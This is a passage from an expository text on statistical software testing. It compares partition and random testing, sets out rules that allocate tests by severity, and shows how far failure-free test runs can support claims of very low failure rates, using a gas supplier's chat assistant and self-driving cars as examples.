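In another experiment, Hamlet and Taylor simulated one exposed class and 24 "hidden" classes, which random tests rarely reach. They adjusted the exposed class's failure rate to keep the overall rate constant. Partition testing was clearly better when the overall failure rate was low and each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs. Random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%. At a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of the 24 hidden classes always fails is about 21%. At 0.1%, it is about 2%, so tests of the hidden classes are usually wasted.

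They also made the failure-prone hidden classes less homogeneous by letting their failure rates vary between 20% and 100% instead of between 90% and 100%. This reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely, and that finding a few classes with high failure rates helps more than making many classes homogeneous.

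The gas supplier's two candidate assistants show how much this matters, since each one's failure rate for routine requests is the other's for emergencies. Suppose the supplier has only 30 tests and gives ten to each class.

| | Random testing | Ten tests per class |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant, worst on emergencies | 51.0% | 82.9% |
| Second assistant, worst on routine requests | 94.9% | 82.9% |

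The figures are detection probabilities. Both rows use the same classes and the same division of tests, but partition testing is much better than random testing for the first assistant and worse for the second. Equal division moves tests from routine requests to emergencies, which helps only if the assistant fails more often on emergencies.

Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, or code that makes its designer uneasy. The method requires some prior idea of where the failures are, and later theorists studied what a tester can safely do without one.

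### The proportional sampling theorem

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined mathematically when partition testing is better than random testing. They showed that if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure, whatever the failure rates.

Classes in practice are rarely the same size. In 1994, Chen and Yu showed that unequal classes have the same guarantee if each receives tests in proportion to its size. This is the *proportional sampling theorem*, and its proof takes only a few lines. Let pᵢ be the share of class i, so that θ = Σ pᵢθᵢ, and give the class npᵢ of the n tests. The logarithm of the probability that every test passes is then

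n Σ pᵢ log(1 − θᵢ) ≤ n log Σ pᵢ(1 − θᵢ) = n log(1 − θ)

The left side is for proportional partition testing and the right side for random testing. The inequality holds because the logarithm is a concave function, which means that an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Proportional tests are therefore no more likely than random tests to pass without a failure. The two probabilities are equal only if every class has the same failure rate. (If some class always fails, the logarithm is undefined, but a test of that class is certain to find a failure.)

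Chen and Yu assumed that testers choose every possible input with equal probability, so pᵢ was the number of inputs in the class divided by the total number. This can't be calculated for the gas supplier, because nobody could count the messages that customers might send. But the proof requires only that the shares pᵢ add up to 1 and that the class failure rates, weighted by these shares, give the overall failure rate. The shares in an operational profile meet both conditions, as long as testers draw demands within each class in proportion to how often they occur in use.

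Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. Any other allocation gives some class fewer than npᵢ tests. If failures occur only in that class, at a very low rate ε, partition testing finds one with a probability of about nᵢε, which is lower than random testing's probability of about npᵢε.

### How large the guaranteed gain is

With 100 tests, proportional allocation gives the supplier's routine, account and emergency classes 90, 9 and 1 tests. For the first assistant, this increases the detection probability from 90.73% under random testing to 90.79%. Random testing would need about 100.3 tests to do equally well, so dividing the inputs into classes saves less than one test.

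The gain can be larger, but random testing is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as likely to detect a failure as proportional allocation with the same number of tests. Under proportional allocation, the detection probability can't exceed 1 or the expected number of failures, nθ, while under random testing it is at least 1 − e^(−nθ). Hamlet and Taylor found the same limit in their simplest model. For example, if one of 1,000 equally common classes always fails, one test per class is certain to find it, while 1,000 random tests find it about 63% of the time.

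Proportional allocation can therefore raise the detection probability by at most 58%. This limit mostly supports Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion, because any larger gain must come from testing some classes more often than they occur. But their word "only" is slightly too strong, because in the 1,000-class model partition testing does better than random testing without testing any class more often than it occurs.

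Proportional allocation usually falls well short of the ceiling. In one version, testers divide the inputs into as many equal-sized classes as they have tests and take one test from each. Chen and colleagues report that when researchers tried this on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, it improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, with gains ranging from statistically insignificant to 27%. This version is practical where equal classes are easy to define, such as equal slices of a numerical range.

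### Fractions of a test

The theorem assumes that every npᵢ is a whole number. With 30 tests, the gas supplier's classes should receive 27, 2.7 and 0.3 tests. If the supplier rounds these to 27, 3 and 0, the detection probability for the first assistant is 50.3%, slightly below the 51.0% of random testing. If the supplier uses 26, 3 and 1, the probability is 54.4%. Rounding therefore makes more difference here than the theorem's guarantee does in the example with 100 tests.

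Chen and Yu's procedure for this problem gives each class one test, then gives each remaining test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. For the supplier, this produces the division into 26, 3 and 1. If failing inputs are few, the procedure maximises the expected number of failures found in the worst case. It no longer guarantees a result at least as good as random testing, but when Chen and colleagues simulated several approximate methods, about 99% of the near-proportional allocations did better on average.

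When dividing tests in proportion to class size gives fractions, a supplier that can rank the classes by failure rate can use the ranking to decide how to round. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) considers ten tests for two classes that make up 64% and 36% of the inputs. Exact proportions would be 6.4 and 3.6 tests, so the supplier must choose either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. The paper's result supports giving the extra test to the class that fails more often. The supplier doesn't need to know the actual failure rates and could base the ranking on expert judgement, past failures or the complexity of each task.

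Ranking the classes by failure rate can also justify a larger departure from proportional allocation. In *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) call a strategy "follow-the-crowd" if it tests classes with higher failure rates more heavily relative to their size. If the ranking is correct, these strategies are also at least as good as random testing. Giving ten tests to each of the supplier's classes follows this rule for the first assistant but breaks it for the second.

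Giving every test to the class ranked worst would maximise the detection probability, but Chan and colleagues advise against it because it could never reveal faults that affect only the other classes. Zualkernan and Lin found a milder form of this problem when they distributed tests in proportion to the number of failing inputs in each class. Their tests revealed up to 47% more failures than random testing did, but up to 12% fewer of the classes that contained failures.

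### When the failure rates are unknown

The theorem compares the two methods for any fixed failure rates. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, instead treated the failure rates as random variables, because testers don't know them in advance. He found that assuming known rates systematically favours random testing. Chen and colleagues report that if the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing's detection probability can be up to k times as high as random testing's, where k is the number of classes.

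Suppose a system has ten classes of input. For each class, independently, there is a 1% chance that the system fails on every input and a 99% chance that it fails on none. One class accounts for 99.1% of use and the other nine for 0.1% each. Ten random tests will nearly always fall in the large class, so they have only about a 1.1% chance of finding a failure. Running one test in each class has a 9.6% chance, nearly nine times as high.

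Dividing inputs into classes helps because it treats ten separate uncertainties as equally worth investigating, whereas random testing investigates only one of them thoroughly. The gain is greatest when the classes differ widely in size and each is nearly homogeneous. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) also defended partition testing and concluded that some earlier claims about its inefficiency were wrong.

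However, most of the extra failures in this example are in classes that customers rarely use. Repairing one of these classes would lower the probability of failure on demand by only 0.001. The repair would be valuable if the class covered gas emergencies, but much less so if it covered questions about a discontinued tariff. The calculation also assumes that rare classes are no more likely to fail than common ones. If developers have concentrated on common requests, the rare classes may fail more often, which would strengthen the case for testing them.

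### Objections to proportional allocation

Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, notes that early studies found no significant advantage for partition testing, and that later ones turned to the proportional version. Ntafos had criticised that version in a 1998 paper as infeasible and unrealistic. Ntafos argued that random testing already distributes tests proportionally on average, so enforcing the proportions only makes partition testing, the stronger method, imitate random testing. Exact proportions can also require an enormous number of tests.

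Chen and colleagues reply that they called proportional allocation a safe method for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but never the best method. They accept approximate proportions, and they point out that partition testing covers every class, while random testing may miss some.

Ntafos is largely right about the size of the gain, as the difference between 90.73% and 90.79% shows. The point about coverage is valid, but proportional allocation alone doesn't ensure coverage. With fewer than 100 tests, the proportional share for the supplier's emergency class is less than one test, so the class gets a test only because the tester rounds up.

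The two sides also disagree about whether running many more tests is worthwhile. In simulations by Ntafos, increasing the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 raised the detection probability only from 93% to 99.95%, which Ntafos considered too small a gain for the extra tests. Chen and colleagues answer that any probability close to 1 is hard to increase, and that in a safety-critical system the difference could mean life or death. They assume that fewer tests might miss the dangerous failures, but detection probability counts finding any failure, however trivial, as a success.

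### What detection probability leaves out

With 1,000 tests of the gas supplier's first assistant, each method has less than a one in ten billion chance of finding no failures, so the theorem compares two probabilities that are both almost 1. But the supplier also needs to know whether its tests will reveal a failure in the emergency class, which accounts for 94% of the expected harm.

Random testing has a 63% chance of revealing a failure on an emergency request. Proportional allocation guarantees ten emergency tests, which raises the chance to 65%. Moving 40 tests from routine requests to emergencies would raise it to 99.5% and still leave 860 tests for routine requests.

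The theorem gives no reason to move those tests, because it ignores severity. A wrong answer about opening hours counts as much as a mishandled gas leak. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis in which Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos did account for severity and found proportional allocation optimal when failures are equally severe in every class.

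## How tests are divided among classes to minimise risk

The gas supplier might want its 1,000 tests to give a high chance of finding at least one failure, or a precise estimate of how often the assistant will fail or how much harm it will do. Or it might expect every test to pass and want to report the lowest possible risk when they do. Each aim leads to a different allocation rule, and the rules assign between 10 and about 900 tests to emergencies.

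Coolen, in *On some statistical aspects of software testing and reliability*, argues that testing in proportion to the operational profile is rarely the best use of a limited budget. Suppose 99% of inputs belong to group A and 1% to group B, and the tester can run 100 tests. Proportional allocation spends 99 of them on A, where the last few add very little, and leaves one for all of B. Coolen thinks the tester should instead build the profile into the quantity to be optimised, such as future failures weighted by their consequences, and calculate the division of tests from that.

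### The most precise estimate

Proportional allocation gives the supplier's routine, account and emergency classes 900, 90 and 10 tests. Some forms of operational testing match these numbers only on average. In the version that Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues describe, the tester picks a class at random for each test, with probability pᵢ, and then picks an input uniformly at random from that class. The supplier would usually run between 4 and 16 emergency tests this way.

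*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman derived for sample surveys in 1934, gives the most precise estimate of the probability of failure on demand. The proportion of failures among nᵢ tests of a class has a variance of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/nᵢ. After weighting by the profile, the estimate for the whole system has the variance

Σ pᵢ²θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/nᵢ

This is a sum of the form Σ aᵢ/nᵢ, and one more test in class i reduces it by about aᵢ/nᵢ². If the reduction is larger in one class than in another, moving a test to that class improves the estimate. At the optimum the reduction is therefore the same in every class, so nᵢ is proportional to √aᵢ. For the variance above, this makes the number of tests in each class proportional to pᵢ√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)).

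With failure rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, the gas supplier's classes would get 848, 132 and 20 tests. The standard error of the estimate would be 0.00470, compared with 0.00478 under proportional allocation. A supplier that only wants to know how often its assistant fails can therefore test in proportion to the profile and lose almost no precision.

Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failures in operation, so that severe failures count for more. According to Chen and colleagues, his method finds the test allocation that gives an unbiased estimate of this cost with the smallest variance. If every failure in a class has the same severity sᵢ, the argument above applies with pᵢsᵢ in place of pᵢ. The supplier should then run 38 routine, 59 account and 903 emergency tests. When the true risk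 per demand is 1.06, this reduces the standard error of the estimated risk from 0.95 under proportional allocation to 0.11. Proportional allocation includes only ten emergency tests, so a single extra failure among them would raise the estimate by 1.0.

Both calculations need the class failure rates, which the supplier doesn't know. It can run a small pilot, estimate the rates and divide the remaining tests accordingly. The thesis *Weighted Statistical Testing* describes a method that repeatedly updates each class's estimated failure rate and number of tests. But the pilot's estimates can be misleading. If the supplier runs ten emergency tests and all pass, which has a 35% chance, the observed failure rate is zero and the formula gives emergencies no further tests.

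### Planning for tests that all pass

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020), which deals with self-driving vehicles, does not need failure rates because it plans for the case in which no test fails. It draws on *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992), which introduced formulas for that case.

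Suppose the tester starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A class with failure rate θ passes t tests with probability (1 − θ)^t. After t passes, the tester should therefore weight each possible rate by (1 − θ)^t. The average rate under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

∫θ(1 − θ)^t dθ / ∫(1 − θ)^t dθ = [1/((t + 1)(t + 2))] / [1/(t + 1)] = 1/(t + 2)

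The estimate is 1/2 before any tests, 1/12 after ten passes and about 1/1,000 after a thousand.

Now write wᵢ = pᵢsᵢ, which is the harm per demand that class i would contribute if it always failed. If class i passes tᵢ tests, the estimated risk per demand is

Σ wᵢ/(tᵢ + 2)

This has the same form as the variance, with wᵢ in place of aᵢ and tᵢ + 2 in place of nᵢ. To minimise it, the tester makes tᵢ + 2 proportional to the square root of wᵢ. For T tests and k classes, this gives

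tᵢ + 2 = (T + 2k) × √wᵢ / Σ√wⱼ

lowest estimated risk = (Σ√wⱼ)² / (T + 2k)

For the gas supplier, w is 0.9 for routine requests, 0.9 for account requests and 10 for emergencies. The square roots are 0.949, 0.949 and 3.162, which add up to 5.060, and T + 2k is 1,006. The best whole-number split is 187 routine, 187 account and 626 emergency tests. If every test passes, the estimated risk is 0.025, compared with 0.035 for equal shares and 0.84 for proportional shares. Nearly all of the 0.84 comes from emergencies, where failures do the most harm, because proportional shares give that class only ten tests and ten passes leave an estimated failure rate of 1/12.

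Severity accounts for most of this difference. In Coolen's example, if failures in both groups are equally severe, the rule moves only six or seven of the 100 tests from A to B. The estimated probability of failure then falls from 0.0131 to 0.0115.

By the same formula, the supplier would need about 2,550 passed tests under the square-root rule to bring its estimated risk down to 0.01, compared with about 3,530 with equal shares and about 101,000 with proportional shares.

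With a small budget, the formula can give a class a negative number of tests, which Haensel and colleagues replace with zero. The supplier can avoid both negative numbers and rounding by assigning tests one at a time, each to the class where a pass would reduce the estimated risk most. The first six tests would all go to emergencies. This method also works if the supplier doesn't yet know how many tests it can run, because a larger budget never takes tests away from a class.

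### Hazards and classes

The version of the rule given here is a generalisation. Haensel and colleagues attach severity to hazards, such as a burst tyre, instead of to classes of driving situation. They test each hazard in each class, and assume that a hazard is equally likely and equally severe in all of them. If hazard e occurs with frequency λₑ and has severity εₑ, their estimated risk is

Σₑ Σᵢ pᵢλₑεₑ/(tₑᵢ + 2)

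where tₑᵢ is the number of tests of hazard e in class i. The number of tests plus two is then proportional to √(pᵢλₑεₑ).

Under these assumptions, a tyre that bursts on a motorway counts for no more than one that bursts in a car park. If there is only one hazard, its frequency and severity cancel out and the division depends only on √pᵢ. The paper's own experiment considered only burst tyres as the use of simulated cars expanded from one city to another, so severity had no influence on how the tests were divided.

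Attaching severity to the class makes more sense for the gas supplier, because the hazard defines the emergency class. A car maker could combine the two approaches by giving each combination of hazard and driving situation its own frequency and severity, and the square-root derivation would still hold.

### Averages and upper limits

An average can hide a substantial chance that the risk is much higher. *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) therefore examines upper confidence bounds on performance weighted by the losses from failures. Chen and colleagues report its finding that, if no test fails, the best allocation is proportional to wᵢ rather than to its square root.

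The upper limit on the risk depends on the worst failure rates the system could plausibly have and still pass all the tests. When the rates are low, the worst case puts all the failures in the class where wᵢ/nᵢ is largest. The tester can minimise the largest ratio only by making the ratio the same in every class.

The table compares six ways of dividing the supplier's 1,000 tests. The standard errors are for assumed class failure rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. The last two columns apply if every test passes.

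| Allocation rule | Routine, account, emergency tests | Standard error of failure probability | Standard error of risk | Estimated risk | 95% upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to frequency | 900, 90, 10 | 0.0048 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 2.59 |
| Neyman, for failure probability | 848, 132, 20 | **0.0047** | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| Neyman, for risk | 38, 59, 903 | 0.0206 | **0.105** | 0.048 | 0.068 |
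| Square root of wᵢ | 187, 187, 626 | 0.0093 | 0.121 | **0.025** | 0.048 |
| Proportional to wᵢ | 76, 76, 848 | 0.0146 | 0.106 | 0.035 | **0.035** |
| Equal shares | 333, 333, 334 | 0.0070 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.089 |

A different rule does best on each of the four criteria (in bold). If the supplier cares about risk, any of the three rules that concentrate tests on emergencies would work reasonably well, and choosing between them matters much less than abandoning proportional allocation. These rules give a rougher estimate of how often the assistant fails overall. They don't bias the estimates, because the supplier still weights each class's result by how often that class occurs in use, which is a simple form of importance sampling.

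If the supplier intends to repair the defects it finds, the best division changes again. Chen and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis by Li and Malaiya, which found that a team with little time should give common inputs an even larger share of tests than their share of the operational profile, while a team aiming for very high reliability through extensive testing should spread its tests more evenly. Cao and colleagues add that removing as many defects as possible can leave users with much lower reliability than removing the defects that affect them most.

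### When tests differ in cost

The rules so far assume that every test costs the same. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, had already derived a square-root rule that allows costs to differ between classes. With a uniform prior in each class, two plus the number of tests in class i is proportional to √(wᵢ/cᵢ), where cᵢ is the cost of one test in that class.

Suppose a safety engineer has to judge the emergency conversations, which makes those tests four times as expensive as the others. With a budget that would pay for 1,000 of the cheaper tests, the supplier should run about 115 routine, 115 account and 192 emergency tests. The emergency tests still use more than three-quarters of the budget.

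Rahrouh also works out how large the budget should be by minimising the cost of testing plus the expected cost of later failures. If the supplier expects M conversations before it replaces the assistant, the best number of tests in class i is √(Mwᵢ/cᵢ) − 2. If severity is measured in pounds, each test costs £5 and M is 100,000, the supplier should run about 710 tests in total. If it expects twelve times as many conversations, it should run about 3.5 times as many tests (2,470).

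A passed test lowers the estimate of the risk but doesn't make the assistant any safer. Testing is worth the money if the results could change what the supplier does, for example by leading it to delay the launch, but the formula doesn't account for that decision.

### Errors in the severity scale

Severity scales are partly a matter of judgement, and Coolen observes that managers with different responsibilities may disagree about whether a failure is minor or major. The square root reduces the effect of such disagreements on how tests are divided. If the supplier valued a mishandled emergency at 100 instead of 1,000, the rule would give emergencies about 345 tests, and at 10,000 it would give them about 844. A hundredfold increase in severity raises the number of emergency tests by a factor of less than 2.5.

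Dividing the tests using the wrong severity also raises the estimated risk fairly little. Suppose the supplier uses 1,000 and later decides that 10,000 was right. The estimated risk, recalculated with the new severity, is 20% higher than it would have been with the best division. If the right figure was 100, it is 33% higher. An error in the severity has a larger effect on the risk figure itself, because the emergency part of that figure is directly proportional to the severity.

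### The number of classes

A more serious weakness of the square-root rule is that its results depend on how finely the tester divides the inputs. Suppose all failures are equally severe and a system passes 1,000 tests. If the tester treats all inputs as one class, the estimated probability of failure is 1/1,002, or about 0.001. If the tester divides the same tests evenly among 200 equally common classes, the system passes five tests in each class, and the estimated probability of failure is 1/7, or about 0.14, for each class and for the whole system.

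The difference comes from giving each class its own uniform prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, so 200 classes start with 200 imaginary failures. If the classes are equally common and their failure rates are independent, the tester is in effect 95% sure, before running any tests, that the system fails on between 46% and 54% of demands. The priors are therefore informative about the overall failure rate, although Haensel and colleagues call them uninformative and regard them as conservative.

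The number of classes also greatly affects how many tests are needed. To reach an estimated failure probability of 0.0001, a tester needs 9,998 passes with one class and nearly 2 million with 200 equally common classes. Haensel and colleagues used 200 classes and a risk limit of 0.0001, and their vehicles started with 1.8 million tests. That number fits their formula only if the limit applies to driving after a tyre has burst. They put the frequency of burst tyres at no more than one in about 3.3 million demands, and multiplying by that frequency would have brought the estimated risk below the limit before any testing.

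The division of tests changes too. If the gas supplier splits its routine class into 100 equally common topics, the rule gives emergencies 278 tests instead of 626, although neither the customers nor the assistant has changed. The estimated risk after 1,000 passes rises from 0.025 to 0.15. A supplier could therefore lower its reported estimate by merging classes, so anyone comparing two estimates needs to know how many classes each is based on.

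### Sharing evidence between classes

Rahrouh found the same problem. In one example, a system must have a 95% probability of completing 100 future tasks without failure, and the prior adds one imaginary failure for each type of task. If all tasks are of one type, the system must pass 1,900 tests. With two equally common types it must pass 3,850, and with four it must pass 7,749. Rahrouh's remedy was to divide a single imaginary failure among the types in proportion to their frequency. The totals for one, two and four types were then 1,900, 1,901 and 1,902.

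This remedy also changes how the tests should be divided. If the gas supplier shares out one imaginary failure and one imaginary success in the same way, the number of tests in each class becomes roughly proportional to pᵢ√sᵢ, which gives 599 routine, 190 account and 211 emergency tests. If all failures were equally severe, the result would be proportional allocation.

The remedy's drawback is that one test can sharply change the estimated failure rate of a rare class. The emergency class receives only a hundredth of an imaginary failure and a hundredth of an imaginary success, so a single pass lowers its estimated failure rate from 50% to about 1%. Such a large drop is reasonable only if the assistant handles either nearly all emergencies correctly or nearly none. That assumption can fail, as it did for the health assistant that recognised strokes but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis.

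The tester can also use a *shared prior*, or hierarchical prior, which assumes that the class failure rates come from a common distribution and uses the results from all the classes to learn about it. Passing tests in one class then lowers the estimates for the others, and dividing the inputs more finely no longer adds a full imaginary failure for each class. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, find that when there are no failures, related methods that use data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than uninformative priors.

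How much information the classes should share depends on the system. Most software falls between two extremes that Coolen describes. At one extreme, all the inputs form one homogeneous class, so a single test shows how the system handles all of them. At the other, each test reveals nothing about any input except the one tested.

For the gas supplier, assuming too much similarity is dangerous. If the supplier assumed that all three classes had exactly the same failure rate, 1,000 passes would give an estimated risk of 0.012 however it divided the tests, even if none of them concerned an emergency. The tests may not reveal the mistake because, as Rahrouh points out, a run without failures can't show that success on one type of task goes with success on another. Separate uniform priors assume too little similarity, so the supplier needs more tests, but good answers about opening hours don't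 count as evidence about gas leaks.

### When a test fails

If the system fails f of the t tests in a class, the estimated failure rate for that class, with a uniform prior, is (f + 1)/(t + 2). One failure among the 626 emergency tests would raise the supplier's estimated risk from 0.025 to 0.041, while one among the 187 routine tests would raise it only to 0.030.

Rahrouh assumes that the system goes into use only if it passes every test, which suits a protection system in a power station. Few language models would meet that condition. With the class failure rates used so far, the supplier should expect about 4 routine, 9 account and 63 emergency failures. These would give an estimated risk of 1.09, which is close to the true risk of 1.06 and about 43 times the figure the supplier had planned for.

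Planning for no failures is odd even under the rule's own assumptions. With a uniform prior, the probability of passing t tests in a row is 1/(t + 1), so all three classes would pass all their tests with probability 1/188 × 1/188 × 1/627, or about one in 22 million. A tester who really held these priors should plan for a wide range of results. To get the most precise estimate of risk on average over all the results that the priors allow, the tester should make tᵢ + 2 proportional to wᵢ instead of √wᵢ. The supplier would then run about 75 routine, 75 account and 850 emergency tests.

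The square-root rule therefore best suits systems that developers have good reason to think will pass. A supplier that expects failures could start with the same rule, since 187 tests in the smaller classes are enough to give a rough failure rate. It could then use the observed rates to divide any further tests by Neyman's formula for risk.

### Rare disasters

A common objection to operational-profile testing is that it neglects rare disasters. Chen and colleagues cite Voas and others, who argued in 1996 that testers must also examine inputs that ordinary use rarely produces, because the software may otherwise be unable to cope with unusual events. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, argue for weighting tests by frequency, which tends to find first the failures that users are most likely to meet. That is a good argument if the aim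 is to reduce the number of failures, but it doesn't answer the objection about their severity.

Severity weights address this for gas leaks by raising the number of emergency tests from 10 to 626. This works only because someone at the supplier thought of gas leaks, made them a class and gave them a severity.

Suppose the supplier did not think of carbon monoxide. One customer in 10,000 writes that the boiler has a yellow flame and the whole family has headaches, and the supplier counts these messages as routine questions about boilers. If a wrong answer has a severity of 10,000, these conversations have a w of 1, more than the 0.9 the supplier assigned to the entire routine class. They would receive 164 of the 1,000 tests as a separate class, but if they are left in the routine class, there is only about a 2% chance that any of its 187 tests will include one.

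A listed class can also go untested if it has never occurred. Haensel and colleagues treat unforeseen events as classes with no recorded demands. Such a class has an estimated frequency of zero, so the rule gives it no tests, however severe its failures would be. For a class absent from 1,000 logged conversations, the upper confidence limit on frequency is 0.3%. If the supplier used that limit instead of zero, a class with a severity of 1,000 would have a w of 3 and receive about 255 tests.

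This doesn't help with hazards that nobody has imagined or whose consequences nobody yet understands. Coolen compares such hazards to a medicine's unknown side effects and notes that statisticians have barely developed methods for testing software under these conditions. One line of research treats severity as something the tester learns during testing, so some early tests can be worth running just to find out how much harm a failure would do.

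## What a test record supports: failure-free runs, small samples and very rare accidents

The estimate 1/(t + 2), used earlier for a class that passes t tests, is an average over all the failure rates a tester thinks possible. A customer or regulator usually wants a promised upper limit instead, such as failure in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. A short calculation gives the number of passed tests needed to support such a promise.

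### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose the supplier wants to claim that the assistant's failure rate is below some limit b. If the true rate were exactly b, the assistant would pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − b)^n, and if it were higher, a clean record would be even less likely. The supplier can make the claim with 95% confidence once this probability is no more than 5%:

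(1 − b)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − b)

For small limits, n is close to 3/b. A single failure raises the number of tests by more than half.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 119 | 188 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
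| Below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

The 95% describes how often the procedure would mislead. An assistant that failed on 2.5% of conversations would pass 119 tests in a row slightly less than one time in twenty. To claim a 95% probability that this particular assistant fails less often than that, the supplier also needs a prior distribution for the failure rate. With a uniform prior, the claim requires 118 passes in a row instead of 119.

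An assistant needs a true failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it passes all 119 tests only 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, it passes them all 74% of the time.

The supplier also has to choose the number of tests before it starts. If it plans 119 tests but extends them to 188 after one failure, hoping to meet the second target, an assistant with a failure rate of 2.5% has about a 7.5% chance of acceptance instead of 5%. Zhao says that continuous monitoring of a service likewise needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

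### A claim about billing conversations

Zhao's hypothetical claim for a billing assistant uses the 2.5% limit. The assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions and recommends when to involve a human. Severe failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The supplier could make the claim if it drew 119 billing disputes from the operational profile and none ended in a severe failure, even if some answers were clumsy.

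It could also make the claim after some severe failures, given enough tests. Zhao's example of an unsuccessful result has an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, which is roughly what 12 severe failures in 667 conversations would give. A test planned from the start for 1,440 conversations could have 26 severe failures, the same 1.8%, and an upper bound just below 2.5%.

A system can meet a limit on its overall failure rate and still fail often on a dangerous class of input. If the gas supplier applied the same 2.5% limit to all its conversations, an assistant that mishandled every emergency could meet it, because only 1% of conversations are emergencies. There is a 30% chance that 119 conversations drawn from the profile would include no emergency. To claim that the assistant mishandles fewer than one emergency in 10,000, the supplier would need about 30,000 emergency conversations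 without a failure. Writing, running and judging them at ten minutes each would take one person nearly three years.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

For some systems, even one failure in 10,000 demands is far too many. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They don't think this is unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

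To find out what a clean record is worth at this level, they ask how long a system will keep working if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose the assessor starts out treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the run, the assessor's weight on each rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the average chance of survival, with the integral running from zero to infinity, is

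∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that had run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure would therefore have only an even chance of running for another billion without failure.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program's failure data, they found that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000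 years.

These waiting times depend on how much faster testers can give a system inputs than it receives them in use. Flight-control software processes at least ten inputs a second, so testers can hardly run it faster than it runs in flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could reach the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Testing is easier to speed up for a chat assistant than for flight-control software, because many copies can hold test conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which is likely to be the slow part of testing a chat assistant.

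IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's strictest safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Some dangerous tasks do not need such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if it replaced surgeons who often fail. The gas supplier could similarly ask how often its call-centre staff mishandle leak reports. If they mishandle one in 200, about 600 failure-free tests would show that the assistant does no worse.

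### Ten years of self-driving mileage

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free calculation to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Zhao and colleagues say the industry prefers to test chosen scenarios because driving that far is expensive and risky.

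By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven almost that far with no human driver, covering 271 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three, chance could account for part of the difference, but if the human benchmark is accurate, the data still support a reduction of at least 87% with 95% confidence. Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity, a difference of 841.

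The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, too few for a precise comparison, and the 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The 275-million-mile figure holds only if no one dies and the failure rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues warn that the rate may not stay constant when the software or the environment changes. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars collected most of this evidence in service, so other road users bore the risk in the meantime.

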